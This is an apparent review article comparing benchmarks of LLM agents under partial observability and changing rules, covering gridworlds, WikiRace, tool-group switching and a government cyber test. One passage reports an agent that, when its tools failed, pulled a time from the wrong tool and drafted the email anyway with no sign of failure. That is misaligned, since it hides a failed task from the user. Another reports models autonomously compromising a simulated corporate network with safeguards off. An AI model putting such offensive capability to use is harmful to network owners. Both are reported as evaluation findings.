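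Most models did worse at exploration. On the first two layouts, six of the nine revealed less of the grid than random moves did. Llama-3.3-70B revealed 16% of the channel layout, compared with 46% for random moves. Sandfuchs and colleagues found that the weaker models tend to go up or right whatever the map looks like. In a corner with walls above and to the right, such a model can repeat the same few moves for more than 100 steps, while random moves eventually lead out.

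The harness probably contributes to this. It shows the model only the current map and the previous one, so the model has no record of how often it has been in the same corner. Sandfuchs and colleagues chose this design because longer histories had also led to confusion and looping. A plain list of visited cells might have avoided both problems.

GPT-5-mini failed every navigation run in the channel, but it revealed 99% of the same layout when its task was to explore, so it could evidently get around the grid. The channel has several shallow bays that seem to lead toward the goal but are dead ends, and a model trying to get closer to a goal has more reason to keep entering them than one that is exploring.

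### Acting before looking

In the maze, many models headed straight up the central columns, which looked like the shortest route based on the cells they could see. The shortest routes actually ran to the left and right. But guessing that unseen cells are free isn't necessarily bad planning.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, measured how much such guesses hurt performance. In one test world, the agent has to fetch a coin from a named room without knowing how nine rooms connect. In the other, it has to move a household object between rooms whose contents it can't see at first. They compared cautious agents, which plan only as far as they have observed, with agents that fill in every missing fact by assumption, write a complete plan and revise it when an action fails. The models were Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B,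 though Gemini-3-Flash played only the coin game.

Both kinds of agent solved a similar share of the problems. In the coin game, the guessing agents made far more failed attempts than the cautious agents. Without information about typical layouts, they made only slightly fewer calls to the model. When the prompt included statistics about layouts (for example, that room 3 lies west of room 8 in 83% of them), the guessing agents needed about 40% fewer calls than the cautious agents.

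After a failed move in these worlds, an agent only has to try again, so guessing does little harm. In the tiger problem, where opening the wrong door loses 100 points, the same habit would be ruinous. The agents that planned by assumption also handled the statistics badly, treating them almost as facts. A route that depends on four independent connections, each present in 83% of layouts, exists only about 47% of the time (0.83⁴). Huang and colleagues gave their agents only accurate statistics, so the experiments don't show how much harm misleading ones would do.

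### Finding a way through Wikipedia

The hidden part of the world is much larger in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on a game where players get from one Wikipedia page to another by clicking links. The test uses a snapshot of 549,232 pages. At each step, the model sees the titles of the current and target pages, a list of the pages it has visited and up to 50 links, and picks one link by number. It has 30 clicks to reach the target. It can't see where the links on unvisited pages lead, so it has to guess from what it knows about the subjects.

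Ziomek and colleagues sorted the games by the length of the shortest route, which is three or four clicks in easy games, five or six in medium ones and seven or eight in hard ones. They ran more than 20 models.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 96% | 70% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 56% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 57% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 60% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 51% | 10% |
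| Llama 3 70B | 85% | 39% | 7% |

With only 100 hard games, differences of a few points between models mean little. It is also unclear how good a score of 29% is, because the only human figures come from a public daily version of the game that was easier than even the benchmark's easy games. People reached the target 98.5% of the time in the daily games. Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 won all of those games and took fewer unnecessary steps than people did. One of the benchmark's hard games runs from Megalocaria to Rojhuwas, and few people could name a page that links to either.

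Part of the difficulty is that models don't always know which pages link to each other. Ziomek and colleagues tested this by asking models whether one page links to another. Among models without reasoning training, those that answered more accurately also won more games. Reasoning models with similar knowledge had win rates up to 20 percentage points higher, which suggests that they used their knowledge better.

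The most common failure was returning to pages already visited. Gemini 3 did this at least once in 86% of the hard games and won only 10% of those, but it won every hard game in which it never did. Claude Opus 4.5 returned to a page in 92% of the hard games and recovered in 12% of those.

These figures exaggerate the harm from loops. A game ends when the agent reaches the target, so a lost game always runs to 30 clicks and gives the agent more chances to revisit a page. Going back can also be right after a wrong turn, but Ziomek and colleagues count a single return as a loop. The number of repeats is better evidence that agents get stuck. In the hard games, Kimi K2 visited its most-visited page 6.2 times on average, and GPT-5 Nano 7.1 times.

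In one game, for example, Gemini 3 had to get from "Luminogram" to "Ionides", a family of Anglo-Greek art collectors. At step 9 it was on the Parthenon page and chose "Athens", predicting that page would link to the British Museum. At step 15 it was back on the Parthenon page and chose "Athens" again for the same reason. It did not note that it was in a loop until step 26, when it chose "Ephesus" instead and went on to reach the target in time.

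The model could see the list of visited pages throughout, so it could have detected the repetition earlier. But each click starts from a fresh prompt that doesn't include the model's earlier reasoning, so at step 15 it had no record of why it had chosen Athens before or what had gone wrong afterwards. Missing notes can't fully explain the repetition, though, because Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 often wrote that they were stuck and then kept alternating between the same pages.

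### Teams that share what they find

Several agents can divide up the search for hidden facts, but each then has to keep track of what the others have learned. In *When LLM Agent Teams Fail at Topological Spatial Reasoning Under Partial Observability*, Gama, Diguet and Ranasinghe (2026) tested this with teams of three agents that have to defuse five bombs in a building. An agent can inspect a bomb only from the same room, and the others learn what it found only if it tells them in a shared chat. Each bomb needs one to three cuts in the right order. A team has 100 rounds and earns 90 points for defusing all five bombs.

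| | 5 rooms | 16 rooms | 53 rooms | 100 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 90 | 90 | 83 | 20 |
| o3-mini | 90 | – | 63 | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | – | 7 | – |

Llama-3.1-70B failed because few of its actions were valid, only 13% in the building with 53 rooms. Invalid actions don't explain o4-mini's collapse at 100 rooms, where 90% of its actions were still valid.

Hidden information doesn't explain the drop well either, because the agents receive the complete map of rooms and corridors every round, and the number of bombs is the same in every building. In larger buildings, the agents have to walk farther and read a longer description. Gama and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the difficulty of planning routes from long texts, which fits these results. But they didn't test a conventional planner or a human team for comparison, so it isn't clear how many bombs a good team could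 defuse in 100 rounds in the largest building.

### A simulated company network

A much longer task gives a different impression of what agents can do. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how well three OpenAI models did at breaking into the simulated network of a fictional company. The institute is a British government body that tests advanced AI models, and Zero Energy is the hardest network it has built for such tests. Its earlier networks had a weak route planted for the models to find. According to its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy had no planted route, and its design had gone through a security review.

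GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, never succeeded. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

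The conditions favoured the models in several ways. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking. The network had automated defences but no security staff to notice and respond to an intruder, and it was smaller than most companies' networks. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. However, the models had no internet access.

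This was a long task under partial observability. At the start, the agent doesn't know which weaknesses the network has, or whether any of them will get it to its goal. It has to find out by trying things, many of which will fail. If a run required 100 correct decisions in a row, an agent that got each one right 99% of the time would succeed in only 37% of runs. The two Astra models succeeded in all 23 runs, so they must have recovered from most of their mistakes. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 usually failed to recover from theirs in the hard Wikipedia games.

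However, no staff defended the network, so the models faced no opponent who changed the situation in response to their actions. The result is therefore evidence about planning with hidden state, but not about planning under changing conditions. It also doesn't measure how efficiently the models planned, since a run can waste many hours and still count as a success. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't prove a sudden leap, because a model that gets most of the way into a network scores zero, just like one that gets nowhere. Thesis9 also reports the institute's view that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different instructions.

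### Why the results look so different

The tests differ in several ways at once, and none of them was designed to separate the causes.

| Test | Newest models | How the agent acts | Limit or typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandfuchs and colleagues | GPT-5 | One of four moves | 400 moves |
| Ziomek and colleagues | Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 | The number of a link | 30 clicks |
| Gama and colleagues | o4-mini | Move, inspect or cut, and send a message | 100 rounds |
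| AI Security Institute | GPT-6.2 Astra | Commands and tools it builds itself | 15.4 hours (median) |

The age of the models is the best-supported explanation. On the company network, changing the model was enough to raise the success rate from zero to 100%. In the gridworld, GPT-5 solved layouts on which most of the other models failed. The published results for the three navigation tests include none of the models that led the field by December 2026, and the best score on the hard games in *LLM-WikiRace* was still 29% when researchers presented it at the ICML conference in 2026. Huang and colleagues' experiments also included none of the leading models, only small or fast ones. But newer models don't always do better. GPT-5.2 won fewer medium and hard Wikipedia games than GPT-5.

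Being allowed to write code probably helps a great deal in the gridworld. A short program can store the map and compute a route to the nearest unexplored cell, and roboticists have used such programs since the 1990s. A model that may only answer "up" or "left" has to reconstruct the map and work out a route again at every step, without running a program. In the network test, according to Constantin, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. Code would help less in the Wikipedia game, because the agent has no copy of the links to search and must use a click to see each new page. Notes on failed routes would be more useful there. Gama and colleagues' agents kept structured notes, but they wrote these themselves and could fill them with errors.

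Text is also an awkward way to present a map, because a language model reads the grid as one long line of characters. The cell directly above the robot appears about twenty characters earlier, while the cell to its left is right beside it. *Evaluating LLM Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025), a NeurIPS workshop study, was designed to address this problem. It compares observations in ordinary language, structured symbols and a mixture of both, and also has models plan several actions at a time instead of one.

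More description can lower an agent's success rate. When Ziomek and colleagues added a summary of the current Wikipedia page to the prompt, Llama 3 3B's success in the easy games fell from 52% to 31%. Two of the three Gemma 3 models improved by a few points or less, and the smallest was not part of the comparison. Command-line output is already text, so an agent working on a network doesn't have to reconstruct a picture from it.

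Familiarity has a similar effect. Models' training data contains a lot about computers and networks, but little about which pages link to an obscure village or beetle. Familiarity can also make small tests look easier than they are. Sandfuchs and colleagues think it plausible that the training data of the three OpenAI models in their study included similar grid tasks, which would explain some of those models' lead.

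The last difference is how much an agent may spend. Gemini 3.1 cost 1.84 cents per click in the Wikipedia game, or at most 55 cents for a whole game. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on the company network cost about 300 times as much. An agent with that budget can abandon one approach and try several others, while an agent with 30 clicks may have lost the game after two wrong turns. Running the newest models on all 100 hard Wikipedia games, with and without notes, would show how much of the difference remains. At Gemini 3.1's prices, all 100 games would cost about $55.

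## Experiments in which the rules change without notice

Since the 1940s, psychologists have tested how people cope with unannounced rule changes, and researchers have adapted several of these tests for language models. The best models match people on the simplest test, card sorting. They do much worse when they have to decide what evidence to collect, or when the change affects a tool they are using for some other task.

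### Card sorting and reversal tests

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a player sees four cards and has to match a fifth card to one of them. The cards differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols, and a hidden rule determines which of these must match. The player learns only whether each match was right. After a run of correct matches, the rule switches without warning, for example from colour to shape.

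The test mainly measures the ability to give up a rule that has stopped working, because there are only three rules to choose from and the feedback after every match is correct. Psychologists count two kinds of error. Perseveration means returning to a rule that the feedback has already ruled out, and failure to maintain set means dropping the right rule after finding it. Both counts are necessary because a player who constantly switches rules rarely perseverates but doesn't keep to the right rule for long.

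*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapted the test for ten language models. The rule switches after five correct matches in a row, and the score for each rule is 5 divided by the number of attempts the player needed. Eleven people averaged 0.78 from memory and 0.84 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, as the models always could. The best models reached or exceeded the human range when they read descriptions of the cards. Models did worse with pictures, and the weaker ones made most of their errors on pictures after finding the right rule.

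Even a perfectly logical player can't score 1, because the first match after a switch will be wrong unless the player anticipates the switch. In the easier version, which has three rules and six rounds, a logical player who doesn't anticipate switches needs six or seven matches for each rule after the first and averages about 0.79, if no card fits two rules at once. People who could see the record scored 0.86 on the text form of this version. Some may have worked out that the rule switches after five correct matches. A player who always changes rules at that point would average about 0.91. Cards that fit two rules could also have raised people's scores.

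Two earlier studies also reported good results. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), models found the matching rule faster than people and kept to it about as steadily. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reports human-level results for models that can process images. However, the card test is famous, and the models' training data very probably includes explanations of it, which a model could use to anticipate the rule change.

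Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used a task that is harder to recognise. The player sees one of four invented words, such as "baf", and answers left or right. A correct answer earns $25 or $5, depending on the word. Without notice, the correct answers for all four words swap sides. A player who understands that the answers swap together can correct all four after one error, while a player who has memorised the words separately gets each of them wrong once.

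People made this inference in a larger share of sessions than the models did. Among the open-weight models, which came from the older Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the share rose steeply with size. In the sessions that Zeng and Wang classed as showing the inference, the models' accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80% on the trial right after their first error, compared with over 90% for people. That jump is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zeng and Wang selected those sessions by accuracy on that same trial. This selection doesn't affect the comparison of how often people and models made the inference.

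### Agents that have to collect their own evidence

Card sorting gives useful feedback after every move, but in AdaExploreBench, Wang and colleagues made agents look for it. In one episode, the agent is a production supervisor with four options, from keeping the current schedule to moving an order to other machines. Each case lists eight facts, such as the labour hours remaining and whether the production line is speeding up or slowing down. Only three affect which option is best, and the agent isn't told which three.

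The three facts combine according to a rule from one of four families. The agent knows the families but not which one applies. In the table, xⱼ is the value of fact j, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and wⱼ is its weight. The margin mⱼ = dⱼ(xⱼ − tⱼ) measures how far the fact lies beyond a threshold tⱼ, where dⱼ is +1 if high values call for stronger action and −1 if low values do. The last column gives the result for facts with values 0.6, 0.3 and −0.4 if all weights are equal and add up to 1, b and all thresholds are 0, all directions are +1, and the second fact has priority.

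| Family | Formula | In words | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | b + Σ wⱼxⱼ | The facts add up, so one can make up for another | 0.17 |
| Conjunctive | Smallest mⱼ | The weakest fact decides | −0.4 |
| Disjunctive | Largest mⱼ | The strongest fact decides | 0.6 |
| Lexicographic | First mⱼ, in order of priority, that is clearly above or below 0 | The most important decisive fact decides | 0.3 |

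A higher result favours stronger action. The software rescales the results so that each option is best in about a quarter of cases before the rule changes.

An episode consists of 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent may make up to 16 cases, called probes, and learn the payoff of all four options in each. The agent loses no points for using probes. It then chooses an option for each of the eight real cases and learns the payoff of each choice. The rule change, which replaces one relevant fact and reverses the effect of another, comes after the fifth, sixth or seventh batch.

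After each batch, the software deletes the cases and the agent's choices from the record but keeps the payoffs and probe results. Wang and colleagues did this so that agents would have to learn the rule from their own probes but could still see from falling payoffs that something had changed. They also tell agents in the instructions that the rule may change and that a much worse batch could be a sign of it. These agents therefore know that a change is possible, unlike the tiger agent whose sensor breaks.

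The main score, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for choices that are nearly right. For each case, the software computes where the chosen payoff lies between the worst (0) and the best (1). If p is the average of these values and r is the average that random choices would get, the score is

(p − r) ÷ (1 − r)

so random choices score 0 and perfect ones score 100%. In one case from the production episode, the payoffs of the four options were 0.14, 0.50, −0.31 and −0.33. Choosing the first option gets 0.57 on the scale from worst to best, and random choices get 0.40 on average. If all cases were like this one, an agent that always chose the second-best option would score 0.17 ÷ 0.60, or about 28%.

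Wang and colleagues ran eight models on 256 episodes each.

| | Calibrated accuracy | Different probes per episode | Old probes repeated after the change | Change correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3% | 88 | 10.3 | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99 | 7.0 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 113 | 16.0 | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 42 | 5.5 | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 23 | 0.7 | 10.0% |
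| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 13 | 0.1 | 10.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 8 | 1.0 | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 5 | 0.2 | 6.3% |

The last column compares the agent's description of the rule just before the change with its description at the end, and gives partial credit for each part of the change the agent described correctly.

For the six models that did clearly better than chance, accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, all six were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

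Much of this fall was avoidable. The payoffs contain no random noise, and the rule can change only between batches. A different payoff on a repeated probe therefore shows immediately that the rule has changed, so the detection delay that applies to unreliable tools hardly matters here. An agent could repeat a few old probes before every batch and detect most changes before losing any points. It would then have at least 64 more probes to learn the new rule.

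Most agents repeated few old probes. GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one per episode, and in 65.6% of episodes it gave exactly the same account of the rule before and after the change. Repeating probes wasn't enough by itself, though. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated more probes than Gemini-3.8-Flash but identified less of what had changed.

### Replaced facts and reversed effects

Across all eight models, agents correctly identified 33.5% of the facts that had entered or dropped out of the rule, but only 10.8% of those that stayed in the rule but reversed their effect.

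The scoring accounts for some of this gap, though probably not all of it. An agent gets credit for a reversal only if it had the direction right both before and after the change. Gemini-3.8-Flash identified 73.6% of the replacements. If identifying a reversal took two independent successes at that rate, the model would have identified about 54% of the reversals, but it identified 27.7%.

GPT-6 Sol made this mistake in the production episode. The rule first called for stronger action when the production line was slowing, but after the change it called for stronger action when the line was speeding up. The agent sent two probes that were identical except that the line was slowing slightly in one and speeding up slightly in the other. The stronger options had higher or unchanged payoffs when the line was speeding up, which was evidence of the change. In the next batch, the agent chose the strongest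 option for a line that was slowing sharply and received the worst possible payoff. At the end of the episode, it correctly identified the fact that had been added to the rule but still said that a slowing line called for stronger action.

An agent with a settled belief about a fact may have less reason to check it than an agent that knows nothing about it. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that agents keep assumptions they have not challenged. The tiger agent with the broken sensor fails in much the same way.

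### Diagnosing the failures

To find out why agents failed, Wang and colleagues also ran the test without a rule change, with past cases and choices kept in the record, and with a minimum number of probes before each batch. They did not run these versions on Gemini-3.8-Flash, the strongest model. The table gives calibrated accuracy.

| | Standard test | No rule change | Past cases kept | Forced probing |
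|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 62.5% | 66.6% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 67.6% | 70.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 50.6% | 33.8% | 38.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 41.1% | 51.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 22.8% | 36.5% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 12.4% | 28.2% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 8.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% |

With Qwen3.5-9B excluded, removing the rule change raised the average by 6.2 points, keeping past cases raised it by 9.4, and forced probing lowered it by 2.0. With Qwen3.5-9B included, the differences are +5.3, +10.3 and −1.4 points.

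Scores rise only modestly when the rule doesn't change, so the change can't be the main reason they are so far below 100%. Most of the shortfall comes from models learning the original rule incompletely. GPT-6 Sol gained only 0.6 points, which is odd because its accuracy fell after the change. It also sent only 57 probes when the rule stayed the same, compared with 99 when it changed, so it may have stopped investigating before it had the rule exactly right.

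Four of the seven models gained more than 15 points when they had records of past cases, even though a past case reveals the payoff of only one option and a probe reveals all four. This shows that they can work out a rule from examples. It also means the standard test understates what some agents could do at work, where a harness would normally keep such records. But Qwen3.8-27B lost 3.9 points when it had the records, and it almost stopped repeating old probes, perhaps because it trusted cases from before the rules changed.

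Forced probing tests whether the agents were simply probing too little. The seven models sent an average of 63 probes instead of 43, but none gained more than about two points, and three scored lower. GPT-6 Luna nearly tripled its probes and lost 2.8 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents probably choose uninformative probes. However, they didn't measure probe quality directly, and an agent that has to meet a quota may send uninformative probes just to reach it. A better test would supply well-chosen probes and see whether scores rise.

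These results have no human score for comparison. Three annotators rated 40 of the episodes, but only for whether the scenarios and changes were plausible. Even an ideal learner would probably fall short of 100%, because it has only 16 probes to work out the rule before the first batch. But a simple program could probably do well. If the rule is additive, the program could test one case, then change each of its eight facts in turn, which would usually reveal the three that matter after nine probes.

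### Tools that silently stop working

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, applied the card-sorting idea to office work. A user asks an agent to arrange a series of meetings, and the agent has three groups of five tools for finding a free time. The tools in all three groups do the same job and have similarly neutral descriptions, but only one group works at a time, and the others return a bare failure message.

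A session lasts 90 turns. Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. After turn 40, the session splits into three copies. In one copy A works again, in another the previously useless group C starts working, and in the third nothing changes. The first two copies split again in the same way after turn 65. Copies share the same history until they split, so Ye could attribute later differences to the change. Ye ran 16 such sessions with each of four models.

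The main measure of accuracy multiplies the results after each shift:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × s₃

Here s₁ is the share of the agent's calls to these tools that went to the working group between the first shift and the second, and the later terms are the same share for later intervals. For sessions that end at turn 65, the product has only two factors.

This measure heavily penalizes caution. An agent that calls the working group and one other group on every turn completes every task, but each share is 0.5, so its Φ is only 0.5³ = 0.125. Another agent finds the working group after every shift in half of its sessions and never finds it in the rest. It completes only half of its tasks, yet its average Φ is 0.5.

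Something similar happened in the real sessions. The table shows the results at turn 65 for the copies where group C, which had never worked before, had taken over.

| | Accuracy (Φ) | Turns without any call to the working group | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 34% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.15 | 57% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 13% | 87% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.06 | 39% | 60% |

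DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to pick one group of tools and keep using it. In one session, it used group A from the beginning and missed the shifts to B and C. When the A tools failed at turn 41, it wrote "All failed", took a time from a tool meant for comparing time zones, and drafted the email anyway. The user would have received a finished draft with no sign that the search for a free time had failed.

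GPT-5.5 usually called the working group along with one or two others, even when nothing changed. At turn 65, its accuracy was 0.28 in the copies with no second shift and 0.27 in those where group A returned, so its low score mostly reflects how it uses tools in general. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the second shift cut accuracy at the same turn from 0.82 to 0.41.

Ye describes GPT-5.5's habit as hedging, but the measure can't confirm this because it doesn't account for the order of the calls. An agent that tried the failed tools before the working one on every turn would get the same score without being deliberately cautious. The extra calls are harmless only because these tools look things up, whereas repeated calls to a tool that sends invitations might send each guest duplicates.

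MiMo-V2.5 had settled on group B by the end of the first 40 turns in only 2 of its 16 sessions, so returning to B can hardly explain its failures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had settled on B by then in 12 of 16, and whenever it missed the later shift to C in those sessions, it went back to B. Psychologists would call DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pattern perseveration, but not MiMo-V2.5's.

Several small additional checks support these results. The differences between models persisted in a second harness, with four sessions per model. In six sessions, Claude Opus 4.8 behaved like GPT-5.5 when group C took over and completed 99% of its tasks, but it switched cleanly to group A when that group returned. Clearer error messages made almost no difference. When the failed tools returned a message that they were temporarily unavailable, accuracy went from 0.06 to 0.05 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.36 to 0.34 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

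### The effect of one instruction

Ye then added a short instruction telling the agent to keep using the tool that had worked most recently, to switch to another group as soon as that tool failed, and to avoid mixing groups. The figures are averages over all the copies, with eight sessions per model instead of 16.

| | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with it | Turns that missed the working group when C took over, before and after |
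|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% → 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% → 52% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% → 44% |

GPT-5.5's result of 0.86 is close to the best possible. An agent that can't foresee the shifts has to waste a call or two after each shift before it finds the new group. If it otherwise makes exactly one such call per turn, it averages about 0.87.

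However, GPT-5.5's large gain is partly due to how performance was measured. The model had already been completing most of its tasks, but calling several groups at once had lowered its score, and the instruction forbids this. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's smaller gain in accuracy probably mattered more in practice, because it had missed the working group twice as often as GPT-5.5.

Only the two models with higher scores on a general index of capability benefited from the instruction. This weakly suggests that following it requires a certain level of ability, since only four models were tested. The weaker two lacked more than a good strategy, because they were given one and still didn't follow it reliably.

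Tool descriptions also affected agents' behavior. In two other settings, server monitoring and cloud storage, Ye described the groups of tools either as rival providers of the same information or as complementary sources. In 53 of 64 matched pairs of sessions, agents used fewer groups when they were described as rivals. On the cloud-storage task, GPT-5.5 called all five groups per turn when they were described as complementary, but only about one when they were described as rivals. Agents told that the sources complement each other have good reason to call them all, so some apparent rigidity or hedging may result from the descriptions.

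### A grid game with every difficulty at once

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) combines hidden state, unknown rules and changing rules in a single game. The agent has to collect three keys on a small grid and leave through a door within a step limit, such as 200 steps. It sees only the 5-by-5 square around it, and up to 20% of the cells it sees may be wrong. Moves sometimes fail, and hazards can spread.

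The agent can use energy to see further for one step, reveal hidden cells nearby, or try a special tile whose rule it doesn't know. If the agent has plenty of energy, the tile produces a key half the time. If the agent is low on energy and there is a hazard next to the tile, the tile produces another hazard. Otherwise, the tile becomes empty.

Conditions such as the reliability of moves can change every 25 steps, and every 50 steps the game may move the agent elsewhere. At step 100, the agent's own abilities change. For example, its moves may fail more often, or looking around may use more resources. Five models played 50 games on each of three grid sizes. The last column combines their wins.

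| | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 | All 150 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% | 29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasise that the ranking depends on the size of the grid. They think this is because different strategies suit different kinds of uncertainty. GPT-5 mini, for example, used more of its early steps to gather information than the other leading models, and needed the fewest steps in the games it won. Qwen3-235B used much of its energy on special tiles at the start.

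Chance is a simpler explanation for most of the instability. On the smallest grid, Gemini 3 Pro led two other models by a single game. Over 50 games, a model with a true success rate of 40% can easily score anywhere from about 27% to 53%. Over all 150 games, the top three models were practically tied.

The experiments on single difficulties are even less certain, since each result rests on five games. Surprisingly, GPT-5.2 won nearly every time when the game moved it every ten steps, and moderate noise seemed to help two of the models. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that disruption can help an agent explore. But a model that wins 40% of its games in the long run will win at least three out of five about a third of the time, and at most one out of five about as often.

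The game is also a weaker test of changing rules than its design suggests. For the four leading models, the average win took between 23 and 85 steps, depending on the model and grid, so many games ended before the agent's abilities changed at step 100. Many of the changes were also at least partly announced, because the agent reads in its instructions that the environment can shift and sees some changes in the log of recent events when they happen.

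Nobody has published a human score for this game either, or the best possible score, which may be well below 100%. By default, the map contains only two keys and two special tiles. If each tile works once and produces a key half the time, even an expert would find the third key in only 75% of games, unless the hidden cells contain another key.

### Why card sorting is easier

The number of possible rules explains part of the difference between card sorting and AdaExploreBench. The easier card test has three rules, while AdaExploreBench has 1,792 kinds of rule before counting weights and thresholds (56 ways to choose three facts out of eight, times eight combinations of directions, times four families). But Ye's agents had only three groups of tools to choose from, and some still kept calling tools from the wrong one for 25 turns.

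The agent's understanding of its task may matter more. In card sorting, the task is to find the rule, but in Ye's test it is to arrange a meeting, and the agent may treat a failed search as an obstacle to get around. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did this when it took a time from the wrong tool. The effect of Ye's instruction fits this explanation, and so does Singh and colleagues' finding that one sentence about the altered conditions recovered most of the lost performance. In both cases, stronger models could adapt once they were told what to look out for, but this doesn't show that they could have come up with the right strategy themselves.

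The right strategy in these tests is also unusually simple, because a failure in Ye's test or a changed payoff in AdaExploreBench is certain proof that the rules have changed. Real tools often fail at random. An agent that switched tools after every failure would abandon a good tool with a 10% failure rate after ten uses on average. Ye suggests making the tools' reliability random in future tests, which would show whether agents can tell random failures from a real change.

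| Test | Strongest models | Runs | Human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting (Haznitrama and colleagues) | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | 3 per model and version | 11 people |
| Swapped answers (Zeng and Wang) | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 sessions for four commercial models together | 41 sessions |
| AdaExploreBench (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-6 Sol, Gemini-3.8-Flash | 256 episodes per model | None |
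| Tool groups (Ye) | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 branching sessions per model, fewer for Claude | None |
| Grid game (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka) | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro | 50 games per model and grid size | None |

Only the two simplest tests have human scores, and the models did better than people on one and worse on the other. None of the five tests included GPT-6.2 Astra, and the company network it broke into had no unannounced rule changes. How well the strongest models handle such changes is therefore still unknown.

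## Tests of tool-using agents whose tasks and tools change

When an agent books travel or helps customers, a price may rise before it pays, a tool may return nonsense, or the customer may change the request. Such problems are more common in this work than having to work out an abstract rule, as in card sorting. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 simulate this kind of work, but in many of them nothing changes during a task, because the obstacle is there from the start or the change comes between tasks.

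### Events during a task

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 227 tasks in which an event disrupts the agent's plan partway through. Each task has a small simulated world, tools that read or alter it, a simulated user and at least one trigger. When a trigger's condition is met, for example because the agent has dispatched a delivery van, the software alters the world or removes a tool.

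Their introductory example is an agent that has to buy the cheapest flight. With invented prices, it goes like this:

1. The agent searches and finds flight A at $200 and flight B at $220.
2. It decides to buy A, which is correct at that moment.
3. Before it pays, the price of A rises to $260.
4. The agent has to read the prices again, although nothing forces it to, because buying A still works.
5. It has to compare all the flights again, since other prices may have moved too, and switch to B.

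An agent that skips the fourth step gets a valid ticket and no error message, but fails the task. Only the state has changed here, because buying a ticket works as before. Other events change the rules. For example, a new customs regulation may close a border crossing to a delivery.

The test has nine kinds of event, three involving time, three involving place and three involving both. Models did fairly well when a deadline passed, when something turned out to be at the wrong site, or when vehicles had moved to another district. They did much worse when priorities changed order, when a route closed, or when one failure caused others further along. In 30 tasks, the event makes the goal impossible, and the agent should recognise this and tell the user.

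| | 197 solvable tasks | 30 impossible tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.8% | 52.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.8% | 52.2% | 34.5% |
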